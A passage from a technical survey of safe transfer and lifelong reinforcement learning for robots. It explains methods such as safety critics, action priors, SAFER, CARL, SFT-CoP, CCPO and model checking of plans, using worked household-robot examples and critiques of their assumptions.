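Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy chooses there. If s is a failure, the value is 1 and the attempt ends. Otherwise the value is the expected value at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ_safe that makes later failures count less. Suppose γ_safe is 0.7, the default in the experiments, and the robot lets go of a cup so near the table's edge that it falls at the next step 30 per cent of the time. Letting go has a value of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the previous action was certain to lead to the robot letting go there, that action has a value of 0.7 × 0.21, or about 0.15.

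The discount also puts some distant dangers below the risk threshold. A certain fall seven steps away has a value of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, and the default threshold is 0.1. The value rises as the fall gets closer, so the critic helps only if the robot can still prevent the fall once the value passes the threshold. A walking robot may be able to catch itself within six steps. But if a robot leaves a pan of oil on a hot ring, the fire may start hundreds of steps later, and the critic's value for walking away would be practically zero.

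### Training the critic and using it

The agent learns a first task in a setting where failures do little harm, and trains the critic at the same time. The agent has to experience failures there, so SQRL uses soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that rewards the agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. SQRL also selects actions more often when their estimated risk is just below the threshold, because these give the most information about the boundary between safe and dangerous actions.

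Training the critic on all past experience would make it too pessimistic. If an early, clumsy policy lifted a glass carefully and then dropped it, the critic would learn that lifting a glass carefully leads to breaking it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it mainly on recent attempts, in which the agent follows its policy with the risky actions removed. On a simulated walking robot, this led to higher reward on the later task.

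The rule for removing actions is called *masking*. If π is the ordinary policy and ε the highest risk allowed, the masked policy is

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q_safe(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the robot would use a fast grip 60 per cent of the time, a slow grip 30 per cent and two hands 10 per cent, with estimated risks of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.1 removes the fast grip, so the robot uses the slow grip 75 per cent of the time and two hands 25 per cent. Real movements vary continuously, so the program draws a batch of candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. In the experiments, such actions usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the attempt.

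On the new task, the agent starts from the masked policy and trains on the new reward. The mask alone would not stop the underlying policy from proposing dangerous actions, so the training objective also includes the term ν(ε − Q_safe(s, a)), where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. In the published procedure, this stage updates the policy and the multipliers but not the critic.

### What the guarantee assumes

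Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries on the new task has a discounted chance of failure below ε. The proof needs four assumptions, which they don't make for the experiments.

The method assumes that any action that can cause a failure at the next step does so with a probability above ε, which excludes rare accidents. If ε is 0.1, a stack of cups that falls one time in twenty violates this assumption. The mask would let the robot carry that stack on every trip, even though the chance of at least one fall grows with each trip.

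Every safe state must also have an action that can lead to another safe state. An arm swinging too fast to stop before it hits a wall has no such action. The assumption is also weak as written, because it requires only some chance of reaching a safe state, even 1 per cent.

The coverage assumption is that pre-training includes every state and action the agent meets on the new task. This assumption would probably fail on the first day in a real home. The simulator may contain 500 kinds of glass, and the family may own a different one with a very thin stem. The critic still returns a number for that glass, but the number alone does not show whether it is based on thousands of dropped glasses or none. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

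The remaining assumption is that the critic gives the true chance of failure for every state and action the agent has experienced. No critic trained on limited data will be that accurate, and masking can make its errors more harmful. The agent looks for the most rewarding actions that pass the mask, so if the critic underestimates the danger of a risky shortcut, training will lead the agent towards it. Gao and colleagues gave much the same reason for blaming many violations in current methods on underestimated cost values.

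A critic that was exactly right in pre-training can still be wrong on the new task because its estimates, like successor features, depend on the dynamics of the old task. For example, a critic trained on dry glasses would underestimate the chance of dropping a wet one, even if the robot had already experienced every arm position and action it will use.

### What the critic did in simulation

In the simplest experiment, an agent whose movements were slightly random had to reach a goal. It could cross a narrow bridge between two pits of lava or take a longer way round. All the methods tested learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning. Its agent fell in about 1 per cent of attempts.

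A four-legged robot trained at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning. With the same kind of pre-training but no critic, it fell roughly three times as often. It also learned more slowly, and its performance sometimes dropped sharply, mainly when it tried new policies that ended in falls. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a version in which the feet had 25 per cent more friction on the new task, to see whether the method could cope with changed dynamics.

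In the hardest task, a five-fingered hand learned to give a cube a quarter turn, and then had to turn it a further eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, including constrained policy optimisation, but earned less reward than the agent without a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues say that the policy can be too cautious on this task.

These results are good evidence that a critic can reduce failures on a harder version of an old task. The robot had the same body and could fail in the same way at both 0.3 and 0.4 metres per second. A household robot that moves from dishwashing to ironing would face a larger change, and its critic might never have received a signal for a scorched shirt.

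Srinivasan and colleagues also varied the risk threshold in the lava task. The agent took the long way round when ε was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when ε was 0.2, although its movements were still random enough to make crossing dangerous. It made the same choices in repeated trials. The researchers recommend setting the threshold during pre-training, because trying out values on the new task would itself be unsafe. But the same threshold applies to every failure, since I(s) is 1 for both a dropped plastic cup and spilled hot oil. A household might accept a 0.2 risk of dropping the cup but would hardly accept the same risk of spilling the oil.

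### Counts and penalties from earlier tasks

An agent can also learn what to avoid from the policies it already has, without a failure signal. In *What good are actions*, Rosman and Ramamoorthy (2012) use the best policies for many tasks in the same state space to learn an *action prior*, which expresses how useful each action is in each state. The agent then explores the less useful actions less often. One way to build such a prior is to count how many earlier policies would choose each action. Suppose a robot at the sink has four actions, each with a starting count of 1, and each of ten earlier policies adds 1 to the action it would choose there. If the robot explores in proportion to the counts, it picks an action that none of the policies would choose 1 time in 14, or about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if it chose uniformly at random. *Action Priors for Large Action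 Spaces in Robotics* (2021) also builds a prior from solved tasks, as an alternative to costly expert demonstrations.

This kind of count measures usefulness, which is only loosely related to danger. Dropping a glass into the sink and switching on the light may both have a count of 1, because neither helped with the earlier tasks. The robot will then try them equally often.

Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, look for actions that were bad across the earlier tasks. These tasks must have the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards, like different destinations in one building. For each task, the program measures how far an action falls short of the best one available:

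w(s, a) = |Q\*(s, a) − max Q\*(s, a′)| / |max Q\*(s, a′)|

The program averages w over the tasks and multiplies the average by normalised entropy, which measures how evenly w is spread across the tasks. If the result exceeds a threshold, the program uses the stored values to infer the action's reward in each task and combines these rewards into a penalty. It learns a separate value function from the penalties while the agent practises the new task, so no extra trials are needed. When the agent is about to explore an action that has a below-average value for the state under this function, the program usually makes it pick another.

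The agreement test is lenient. An action scores about 0.65 if it was the best choice in one of four tasks and 90 per cent below the best in the other three. That is well above the threshold of 0.35 in the main experiment, so the program can select an action that the robot sometimes needs.

In that experiment, an agent that had learned to reach four places on a grid had to learn to reach a fifth. Most of the actions the program selected were collisions with obstacles, and the agent collided less often than one without the penalties. The method also reduced collisions in a simulation with 12 hazards and continuous movement. A Lagrangian method was much safer in that simulation but learned the task poorly. It had direct access to the safety constraint, whereas the program had to infer danger from rewards.

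Karimpanal and colleagues calculate how the method changes the chance that an exploratory action is unsafe. Compared with random exploration, it is multiplied by

1 − ρ(|A|C − U)/(|A| − U)

where |A| is the number of actions, U is the number of unsafe ones, ρ is how often the program applies the penalties, and C is the share of unsafe actions that they identify. With four actions, one of them unsafe, and ρ at 0.95, the results are:

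| Share of unsafe actions identified | Chance of an unsafe action, relative to random exploration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.32 |

In the last row, exploration is more dangerous with the penalties than without them. The formula assumes that the program blocks as many actions as are unsafe. If the program blocks a harmless action instead of the dangerous one, the agent picks the dangerous action one time in three rather than one time in four.

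Karimpanal and colleagues keep ρ slightly below 1, blocking actions only 95 per cent of the time, because an agent that never tries an action cannot find out that it has become safe. The agent will therefore sometimes take an action that the penalties correctly mark as dangerous.

The experimenters also tested whether old penalties were a useful starting point in a changed building. The penalties helped when the experimenters added or removed obstacles, but when they moved most obstacles two squares up and to the right, the penalties gave no benefit and slightly increased the initial error.

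### Skills from safe and unsafe examples

Another approach gives the agent a set of skills. A network learns from recorded behaviour to turn a simple input z into a sensible movement for the present state. On a new task, the agent only has to learn which z to choose, which is easier than choosing motor commands. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) shows that training the network only on safe examples can fail to prevent unsafe actions, because these actions then lie outside the training data and the network may still assign them high probability.

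Their method uses both safe and unsafe examples. Training increases the value of

log p(a_safe | s, c) − λ log p(a_unsafe | s, c)

so that the network makes safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The weight λ sets how strongly the unsafe examples count. The *safety variable* c is a short summary of recent states, which the network needs because danger depends on context. Slack and colleagues point out that a robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast iron pot in which something is cooking.

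They built 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm lifts an object out of a box without touching the box, as in the game Operation. They then trained agents on six of the harder tasks for 50,000 steps each. The table gives the average number of safety violations, with the success rate in brackets.

| Task | Learning from scratch | Skills from safe examples only | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 (0%) | 6,332 (0%) | 610 (21%) |
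| 2 | 876 (0%) | 307 (13%) | 51 (87%) |
| 3 | 1,055 (0%) | 13 (26%) | 10 (89%) |
| 4 | 2,736 (0%) | 541 (16%) | 455 (28%) |
| 5 | 2,188 (0%) | 2,414 (34%) | 1,707 (54%) |
| 6 | 756 (2%) | 932 (6%) | 7 (83%) |

On task 1, the agent that used skills learned from safe examples had three times as many violations as the agent that learned from scratch, although its runs varied widely. Transfer can therefore make learning more dangerous even when all the examples used were safe. SAFER had the fewest violations on every task, but on tasks 3 and 4 the difference between it and the agent that used skills learned from safe examples was well within the variation between runs.

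Slack and colleagues also limited the agent's choice of z so that at most 15 per cent of the permitted actions in the recorded data were unsafe. With a much tighter limit, the agent did little harm but could not complete the task. They acknowledge that the method needs a large, well-labelled set of examples, including some of unsafe behaviour. A developer can record a simulated arm touching a box thousands of times, but would struggle to collect realistic examples of a robot injuring a child.

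### Caution from varied surroundings

An agent that has trained in many different surroundings can use its uncertainty about a new one as a reason for caution. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compare this to a person driving a rental car for the first time, who goes slowly and takes wide turns. Their method, CARL, works as follows:

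1. In simulation, the agent drives cars of many widths without being told the width. The program trains several models to predict where an action leads and whether it ends in a catastrophe.
2. In a new car, the program compares possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest R(A) − λg(A). R(A) is the average predicted reward and λ sets the weight of the risk g(A). To calculate g(A), the program takes the share of models that predict a catastrophe at each step and adds these shares up.
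3. The car carries out the first action, and the program updates the models with the result and plans again.

If two of five models predict that the car will touch the road's edge at some step, that step adds 0.4 to the risk. As the car gathers data, the models' predictions should agree more closely, and the agent can drive less cautiously.

The simulated cars were between 0.05 and 0.10 units wide in training. At a width of 0.20, CARL was the only method that made the turn, and its collision rate fell over the ten attempts. CARL was less successful in a pole-balancing task with training poles of length 0.4 to 0.8. With poles of 1.5 or longer, nearly every method failed on every attempt, and CARL's only advantage was that it kept the pole up for longer. Within the training range, where caution matters less, it did slightly worse than a planner that ignored risk.

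CARL also has a version without catastrophe labels, which judges each sequence by the worst half of its predicted rewards. When a simulated hand had to rotate two balls of unfamiliar sizes, this version dropped them more often than the planner that ignored risk, while the version with catastrophe labels dropped them less often. This supports recording danger separately from reward, at least when the old and new tasks share the same kind of catastrophe. For example, a car twice as wide hits the edge of the road sooner, but the models have already learned that hitting the edge is a catastrophe.

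### An action whose danger is new

Suppose a robot has worked in 200 homes. In each, it left the garden door open while it took out the rubbish, because this saved time, and no harm came of it. The next home has a toddler indoors and a pond in the garden. If the experience from the 200 homes guides the robot's estimates as usual, the outcome is similar for every method:

| What the robot has learned | Effect in the new home |
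|---|---|
| Safety critic | The estimated risk is near zero, so the mask allows the open door |
| Action prior | The high count makes the robot leave the door open more often than at random |
| Penalties from earlier tasks | The action was never bad, so it has no penalty |
| SAFER's skills | The examples of an open door have the label "safe", so the action is likely |
| CARL's models | The models agree that no catastrophe will follow, so the planner adds no risk |

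A robot with the action prior and SAFER's skills may be more dangerous than one that starts with no earlier training, which would sometimes have shut the door by chance.

The robot might do better if it notices the toddler. The state would then be unlike any in its training, so the critic's estimate could be high or low. CARL's models might make different predictions, which would make the robot more careful. But they might also make the same wrong prediction, because they all learned from the same 200 homes.

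*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that does not depend on examples of each danger. It represents the agent's uncertainty about the reward function and uses that uncertainty to construct a robust policy. The algorithm produced cautious behaviour without task-specific safety information in a sequence of tasks where the right form of caution was less and less obvious. This could help with the garden door if the toddler's presence made the robot uncertain about the reward for leaving it open. However, a new rug or a visiting aunt might make the robot just as uncertain, and a robot that was cautious about everything unfamiliar would get little done.

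If the 200 homes are a random sample of the homes the robot will serve, one can be 95 per cent confident that the habit is harmful in no more than about 1.5 per cent of homes. That could still be 150 homes out of 10,000. Leaving the door open a thousand times in each of the 200 homes would not improve this figure, because repeated trials in a home without a toddler don't show what would happen in a home with one. If the maker had tested the robot only in homes without children, the figure would not apply to homes with children.

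More recent work relies less on a critic's estimates but does not solve this case. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes SOOPER, which gives the agent a conservative policy from recorded data or a simulator. The agent explores optimistically using probabilistic models and falls back on the conservative policy when pessimistic predictions indicate that it should. The paper proves that this keeps the agent safe throughout learning and includes experiments on real hardware. In the new home, however, the method would prevent an accident only if the robot predicted harm from the open door and the conservative policy then shut it. A policy that was conservative in 200 homes without toddlers may leave the door open. The method of Gao and colleagues, which stores unsafe states so that the agent can avoid them later, would help only after the first accident.

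More training on the same 200 homes cannot solve the problem by itself. As with the two buttons in the invoicing service, the robot needs information from another source, such as a parent telling it to keep the door shut. Plaut and colleagues' agent could ask for that information only if it recognised the situation as unfamiliar.

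## Keeping to safety limits over a sequence of tasks

When a parent tells the robot to keep the garden door shut, the robot gains a safety limit without having to learn it from accidents. It can still break that limit later, because its policies for different tasks share knowledge that changes as it learns. Practice at loading the dishwasher may therefore alter how it behaves near the door. Researchers have looked for ways to give each task its own limit and keep every policy within its task's limit while the shared knowledge changes.

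### A shared basis with separate limits

Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, build on PG-ELLA, the lifelong learning method that Isele later applied to mobile robots. The policy for task t is a list of d numbers, α_t, such as the settings of a controller. The agent assembles this list from shared knowledge:

α_t = L s_t

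L is a matrix with d rows and k columns, which all tasks share. Each column is a reusable piece of knowledge, and the k coefficients in s_t determine how much of each column task t uses. Every task also has limits on its parameters:

A_t α_t ≤ b_t

The designers choose A_t and b_t, for example to limit the torque or acceleration of a joint.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, speed and grip, and L has the single column (1, 2). The coefficient for plates is 2, so the plate policy is (2, 4). The coefficient for glasses is 1, so the glass policy is (1, 2), which is within the designers' maximum grip of 2 for glasses. The robot now practises with plates and learns that a firmer grip works better, which changes L to (1, 3). The plate policy becomes (2, 6) and the glass policy becomes (1, 3). The robot would now grip glasses too hard, although it hasn't handled one since it last obeyed the limit.

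The method corrects this in every round of learning:

1. The agent practises one task, which may be new or familiar, and records the results.
2. The program improves L while holding the coefficients fixed, then improves the coefficients while holding L fixed. It repeats this several times and ignores the safety limits.
3. The program *projects* the result into the allowed set. This means that it looks for the nearest values of L and the coefficients that satisfy the limits of every task seen so far.

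In the example, the program could reduce the coefficient for glasses to 2/3, which gives a policy of about (0.67, 2). The robot would then handle glasses more slowly but stay within the limit. The program also keeps the size of L between two bounds so the shared knowledge remains informative.

### Regret over many rounds

Bou Ammar and colleagues measure performance by regret, the agent's total loss beyond that of the best fixed choice made in hindsight:

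regret = Σ lⱼ(θⱼ) − min Σ lⱼ(u), where the minimum is over all u in K

Here θⱼ is the agent's choice of L and all the coefficients in round j, lⱼ is the loss on that round's task, and K is the set of choices that satisfy the limits. The fixed choice u includes separate coefficients for each task, so it can still give each task a different policy.

They prove that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, R, even if an adversary picks the order of the tasks. Regret of 10√R, for example, would be 100 after 100 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000, so the average per round would fall from 1 to 0.1. They say that regret grows in proportion to R with earlier lifelong methods, so the average may not fall.

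The proof treats the loss as linear around the previous round's solution, and assumes that actions follow a normal distribution and are limited in size. The constant in front of √R grows with the number of different tasks, and the program needs R in advance to weight the rounds correctly. The program also departs from the theory because L and the coefficients multiply each other, so it solves for one at a time and may not find the nearest allowed combination.

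Regret measures how well the agent does its tasks, and safety enters only through K. If the designers wrote limits that allowed a dangerous policy, the agent could use that policy and still have low regret.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments simulated three systems: a weight on a damped spring, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors). For each system, the researchers created ten tasks by changing physical properties such as mass or inertia. In each round, the agent practised one task for 50 attempts of 150 steps. Training ranged from 150 rounds for the spring to 10,000 rounds, or 500,000 attempts, for the quadrotor.

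On tasks without safety limits, the new method started better and learned faster than both PG-ELLA and an ordinary policy gradient method, even though the latter received 50 extra attempts per round. The researchers tested the limits separately, by marking out a safe region of parameter values and counting how often each method had to observe a task before its parameters were inside. The slides by Bou Ammar and colleagues give these averages:

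| System | Safe lifelong method | PG-ELLA | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a spring | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| Cart and pole | 1 | 309 | 320 |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 510 | 545 |

The figures in the first column follow almost directly from the method, since it projects the parameters into the allowed region at the end of each round. The other two methods did not use the region and reached it only because the best policy happened to be inside. A fairer comparison would have been with PG-ELLA with the same projection added at the end.

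A count of 1 also doesn't mean the agent was safe from its first attempt, because the agent collects its first batch of data on a task before the program projects that task's policy. If the batch is 50 attempts, as in the main experiments, a household robot could break many glasses before the first correction.

### Limits on parameters and limits on states

The projection keeps the parameters within their limits, but this does not ensure that the robot behaves safely. Suppose a controller pulls the robot's arm towards a target with a force of α times the distance in centimetres, and the designers require α to be at most 2. The force is then at most 10 units when the arm is 5 centimetres from the target, but it can reach 100 units at 50 centimetres. The limit on α also stays the same whether or not a toddler is standing between the arm and the target.

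Engineers can sometimes convert a limit on force or position into a limit on parameters, but they need to know which states the robot will visit and how it will move. This information is often unavailable when a robot starts learning a new task. The conversion may also have to change between tasks. Bou Ammar and colleagues note that small changes to their simulated systems greatly altered the best policy. The safe range of parameters could shift just as much, so parameters that are safe for one quadrotor may be unsafe for another with different inertia.

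### Successor features with a cost limit

A limit on expected cost comes closer to what the household wants, because the cost depends on the states the robot visits. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, combine such a limit with successor features, the expected feature totals that let an agent calculate an old policy's value on a new task. Their method, SFT-CoP, assumes that the cost, like the reward, is a weighted sum of the features. The agent can then calculate both the reward and the cost that each stored policy would have on the new task. In each state it takes the action with the highest value of

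ψᵢ(s, a) · w_r − λ ψᵢ(s, a) · w_c

over all stored policies i. The weights w_r and w_c define the reward and the cost, and λ is again the price of one unit of cost. (Feng and colleagues write the limit as a minimum for a safety score, which comes to the same thing.)

The cleaning robot's policy A removed 10 units of dust and made 8 of noise, while policy B removed 6 and made 1. Suppose the robot is now rewarded only for removing dust, and the household sets a noise limit of 4, which only B meets. If each unit of noise subtracts λ from the score, A scores 10 − 8λ and B scores 6 − λ, so the robot chooses B when λ is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

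The robot can earn more than 6 by alternating between A and B. If it uses A three sevenths of the time, its average noise is (3/7) × 8 + (4/7) × 1 = 4, exactly the limit, and its average reward is 54/7, or about 7.7, the most that any mixture of A and B can earn within the limit. But if the robot picks one policy each evening, the noise will be twice the limit on three evenings out of seven. If the neighbours complain whenever the noise exceeds 4, they will complain on those evenings even though the average is within the limit.

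### Finding the price before the work starts

The robot that broke plates learned the right penalty only by breaking them. SFT-CoP can estimate the price without a trial on the new task, provided that the robot knows w_r and w_c:

1. Start with a price of zero.
2. Find the stored policy with the highest score at the present price.
3. Raise the price if that policy exceeds the cost limit, and lower it if the policy is below the limit, but never to less than zero.
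4. Repeat with smaller and smaller changes.

For the cleaning robot, A scores best when the penalty weight is zero, but it exceeds the limit by 4. With a step size of 0.2, the weight rises to 0.8. B now scores best and is 3 below the limit, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls to 0.5. If the step sizes continue as 0.2/3, 0.2/4 and so on, the next weights are about 0.77, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.63, and they converge to 4/7.

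Feng and colleagues prove that the penalty converges if some mixture of the stored policies satisfies the limit. But an agent's stored policies can offer no safe option for its next task. If the household allowed only 0.5 units of noise, A, B and every mixture of them would be too loud. The penalty would rise forever, and the robot would choose B, the quieter policy, which would still make twice the permitted noise.

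A small error in the penalty weight can have a large effect. The robot prefers A at 0.57 and B at 0.58, so a difference of 0.01 determines whether it is well within the limit or at twice the limit. In practice, the robot would usually choose among the policies separately in each state, so its behaviour need not change so abruptly.

The best weight on safety penalties depends on the state, so SFT-CoP re-estimates it as the agent works. Each estimate compares only future penalties with the original limit, so a robot with a noise limit of 4 units that has already made 3 could plan as though it could make 4 more. A shield that checks only the remaining risk has the same flaw.

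### What the SFT-CoP bound covers

Feng and colleagues' theorem extends the one for ordinary successor features. It bounds how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the new task. The bound is tighter when the new task is close to an old one, which now requires similar costs and optimal Lagrange multipliers (the weights on the costs) as well as similar rewards. Errors in the estimated multiplier and in the successor features loosen the bound.

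The shortfall is in a combined score, however, which is the reward minus the price times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. At the best price of 4/7, the cleaning robot's options compare as follows:

| Policy | Dust | Noise | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 − (4/7) × (8 − 4) = 7.7 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 − (4/7) × (1 − 4) = 7.7 |
| A three sevenths of the time, otherwise B | 7.7 | 4 | 7.7 |

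All three have the same score, so a robot that always used A would have no shortfall, even though it made twice the permitted noise. A small shortfall therefore does not guarantee that the agent keeps to the limit.

### SFT-CoP in simulation

Feng and colleagues used versions of Barreto and colleagues' two tests, with traps in the four-room grid world and six unsafe regions around the two-jointed arm. The rewards for the objects in the rooms changed 128 times, once every 20,000 steps. They also tested a wheeled robot that could earn reward by pressing buttons, one of which was inside a trap.

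SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures among the methods that transferred knowledge. One of the others subtracted the cost from the reward. Another penalised variation in the total reward, on the theory that danger makes results unpredictable. This penalty also led the agent to avoid harmless objects that gave a reward only 5 per cent of the time, because they too made the total vary, whereas SFT-CoP collected them. SFT-CoP and the method that penalised variation were about equally safe when the traps were active only some of the time.

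Methods that learned every task from scratch did much worse. Constrained policy optimisation, for example, needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy for the arm, but each task lasted only 100,000. This is good evidence that transfer can help an agent meet a cost limit sooner, at least when the tasks have the same dynamics.

The researchers also separated the effects of the method's two parts. In the grid world, the agent failed more often with a fixed price of 0 or 1 than with an estimated one. When it estimated the price without combining the stored policies, it failed about as rarely as with the full method but earned less reward. So estimating the price seems to account for most of the safety, and combining the policies for much of the reward.

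SFT-CoP did not stop the agent from failing while it explored. In the grid world the agent chose a random action about one time in eight, and the wheeled robot did so one time in four. When the researchers turned off random exploration after task 64 of the grid world, failures almost ceased, so the earlier failures had come mostly from exploration, which the penalty for failure does not restrain. A safety critic's mask could have blocked some of those random actions, but the critic would have needed to learn about the traps beforehand.

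SFT-CoP has two further limitations that matter for robots. If the dynamics change, as with the worn brush, both its cost and reward estimates become wrong. It also works only with a fixed set of actions. Feng and colleagues leave open how to learn a policy with continuous movements, or one that chooses actions at random, with a similar guarantee. The cleaning robot's best result, 7.7, required choosing at random.

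### A starting policy for constrained tasks

An agent can use earlier tasks to find a good starting policy for the next one, instead of choosing among old policies. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this kind of meta-learning to constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). Within each task, the agent uses an algorithm called CRPO, which changes the policy to earn more reward unless the policy breaks a limit. CRPO then changes it to reduce the quantity that exceeds the limit. After the task, a second algorithm updates the starting policy and step size for the next one.

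For a single task, the final policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most

2D/(αM) + αC

D is the KL divergence between the best policy for the task and the starting policy, which measures how much their choices of action differ. M is the number of updates, α is the step size, and C is a constant that grows with the number of states and actions. The shortfall in reward has the same bound. With the best step size, the bound is 2√(2DC/M), so a starting policy with a quarter of the divergence halves it.

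D can be smaller when the tasks are more similar. Suppose that in half of all homes the best policy carries glasses one at a time on 90 per cent of trips, and in the other half on 10 per cent. The best common starting policy does so on 50 per cent of trips, and D averages about 0.37. If the best policies instead carry glasses one at a time on 60 and 40 per cent of trips, D averages about 0.02. Khattar and colleagues use the lowest possible average of D as their measure of task similarity, D\*².

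Suppose they knew the best policy for each task once it was over. Then the bound on the average excess cost after T tasks would be proportional to

√(log T / T + D\*²) / √M

The first term inside the square root arises because the best starting policy isn't known in advance, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. After 1,000 tasks it is about 0.007. For the homes with shares of 90 and 10 per cent, D\*² is over 50 times as large, so further tasks would hardly improve the bound.

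The agent doesn't know the best policies, so the program uses the ones it has learned and estimates which states they visit. This adds an error term, and the part that depends on T shrinks more slowly. Khattar and colleagues also give a version for environments that change over time, in which the best starting policy may change from task to task.

The constants make these bounds very loose. With 100 states, four actions, γ at 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, C is 1.6 billion. The discounted cost can never exceed 100, but the single-task bound falls below 100 only after about 470,000 updates if D is 0.37, or about 26,000 if D is 0.02. Similarity between tasks can therefore help a lot, but neither bound would give a household useful assurance of safety.

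### Averages over tasks

Khattar and colleagues' bound applies to the policy that CRPO returns after M updates, not to what the agent does during those updates. It also limits only the average over tasks, so a task below its limit can offset one above it. If a robot finishes 1 unit below the limit in each of nine homes and 9 units above it in a tenth, its average excess is zero even though it was unsafe in the tenth home.

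The proof also requires the starting policy to give every action at least a small probability in every state. Otherwise the agent might never try an action that turns out to be best, and D could be infinite. The requirement makes sense for a learning algorithm that must work on any task, but it rules out a starting policy that never takes actions people know to be dangerous, such as swinging a robot's arm while a toddler is beside it.

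In experiments with little similarity between tasks, the method reached higher rewards and lower costs sooner than several simpler ways of choosing a starting policy. The environments included a frozen lake with holes in different places and a two-link pendulum that the agent had to swing up. On the pendulum, an agent that started from another task's policy earned high reward but broke both of its safety limits. Starting from the average of earlier policies worked poorly even when the tasks were similar, possibly because the tasks interfered with one another.

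### A limit that can change after training

Sometimes only the strictness of the limit changes. The household might allow 4 units of noise during the day and 1 at night. The robot could learn a separate policy for each limit, but this would take a lot of practice. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one policy that receives the limit as an input, so its behavior should change when someone changes the limit.

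Their method, CCPO, first learns from agents that practise under a few different limits. It estimates the reward and cost of an action as

Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε)

where ε is the limit. This resembles successor features, except that z depends on the limit instead of the reward. CCPO can therefore estimate values for limits that no agent has practised under. For each of many limits, it then calculates which actions give the most reward at an acceptable cost, and trains the policy to imitate them.

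The researchers trained the policy with cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it with 13 limits from 10 to 70. In the tests, simulated robots had to run between two boundaries or move in a circle without leaving a safe area. The table gives the average amount by which the cost exceeded the limit, counting any cost below the limit as zero excess. One rival method added the limit to the policy's input without the other steps, and another blended the policies trained for the two nearest limits.

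| Task | CCPO | Limit added to the input | Blended policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Car, circle | 1.6 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Drone, circle | 0.3 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Drone, run | 0.2 | 8.7 | 48.0 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 3.1 | 8.5 | 0.2 |

CCPO was safer than both other methods on four of the five tasks. Blending was safer for the four-legged robot, but earned about 5 per cent less reward. It did badly with the running drone, whose movements depend on its controls in a complicated way, so an action halfway between two safe ones may be unsafe. Blended policies trained with six limits instead of three still did much worse than CCPO on average over the other four tasks.

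Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the violation under limits not used in training, and this bound shrinks as the number of training limits grows. The proof assumes that the training limits are evenly spaced, that values split into ψ and z as above, and that z is close to a polynomial in ε. The last assumption might not hold for a robot whose best behaviour changes abruptly at some limit. For instance, the cleaning robot might switch from B to A as soon as the household allows 8 units of noise.

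CCPO solves a narrower problem than the one in the garden door example, because the limit can change but the definition of cost stays the same. A parent could make the robot stricter about noise by entering a smaller number, but changing the number would not make it treat an open door as newly dangerous. The tests also measured the agents' behaviour after training, when they had already practised and made their mistakes.

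### Checking a plan after every change

The guarantees so far hold on average or for parameter values. An older approach checks every sequence of actions the agent's plan allows, and checks again after the agent learns something. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, named it after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to harm a human. That law is too general for a program to check, so designers have to replace it with specific properties, such as "Never delete a user's file".

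The agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with arrows that show which actions lead from one to another. The agent uses it as follows:

1. Before release, a program verifies that the plan has the required properties, and the designers repair it if it does not.
2. In use, the agent changes the plan to deal with something unexpected.
3. The agent verifies the changed plan.
4. If the plan fails, the agent uses the counterexample from the check to choose a different change or repair the plan.

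The check, called model checking, searches all the states that the plan can reach. It either confirms the property or produces a sequence of actions that violates it. If the agent waits for the result before using the changed plan, it can catch a bad change before it causes harm. By comparison, CRPO responds after the current policy has broken a limit.

Searching every state can take too long. In Gordon's example, one planetary rover collects samples, another carries them, and a lander receives them. Each rover's plan has two states and the lander's has three, so the joint plan has 12. Thirty rovers with two states each would have over a billion joint states. An agent that needs to respond quickly can't repeat such a search after every small change.

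Gordon proves that certain learning steps preserve certain classes of properties, so the agent can take those steps without rechecking its plan. For example, if a software agent's plan never deletes a user's file, removing some of the action sequences the plan allows can't make it delete one, but adding a new sequence might. For learning steps without a guarantee, Gordon developed algorithms that recheck only part of the plan. In her tests, one was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

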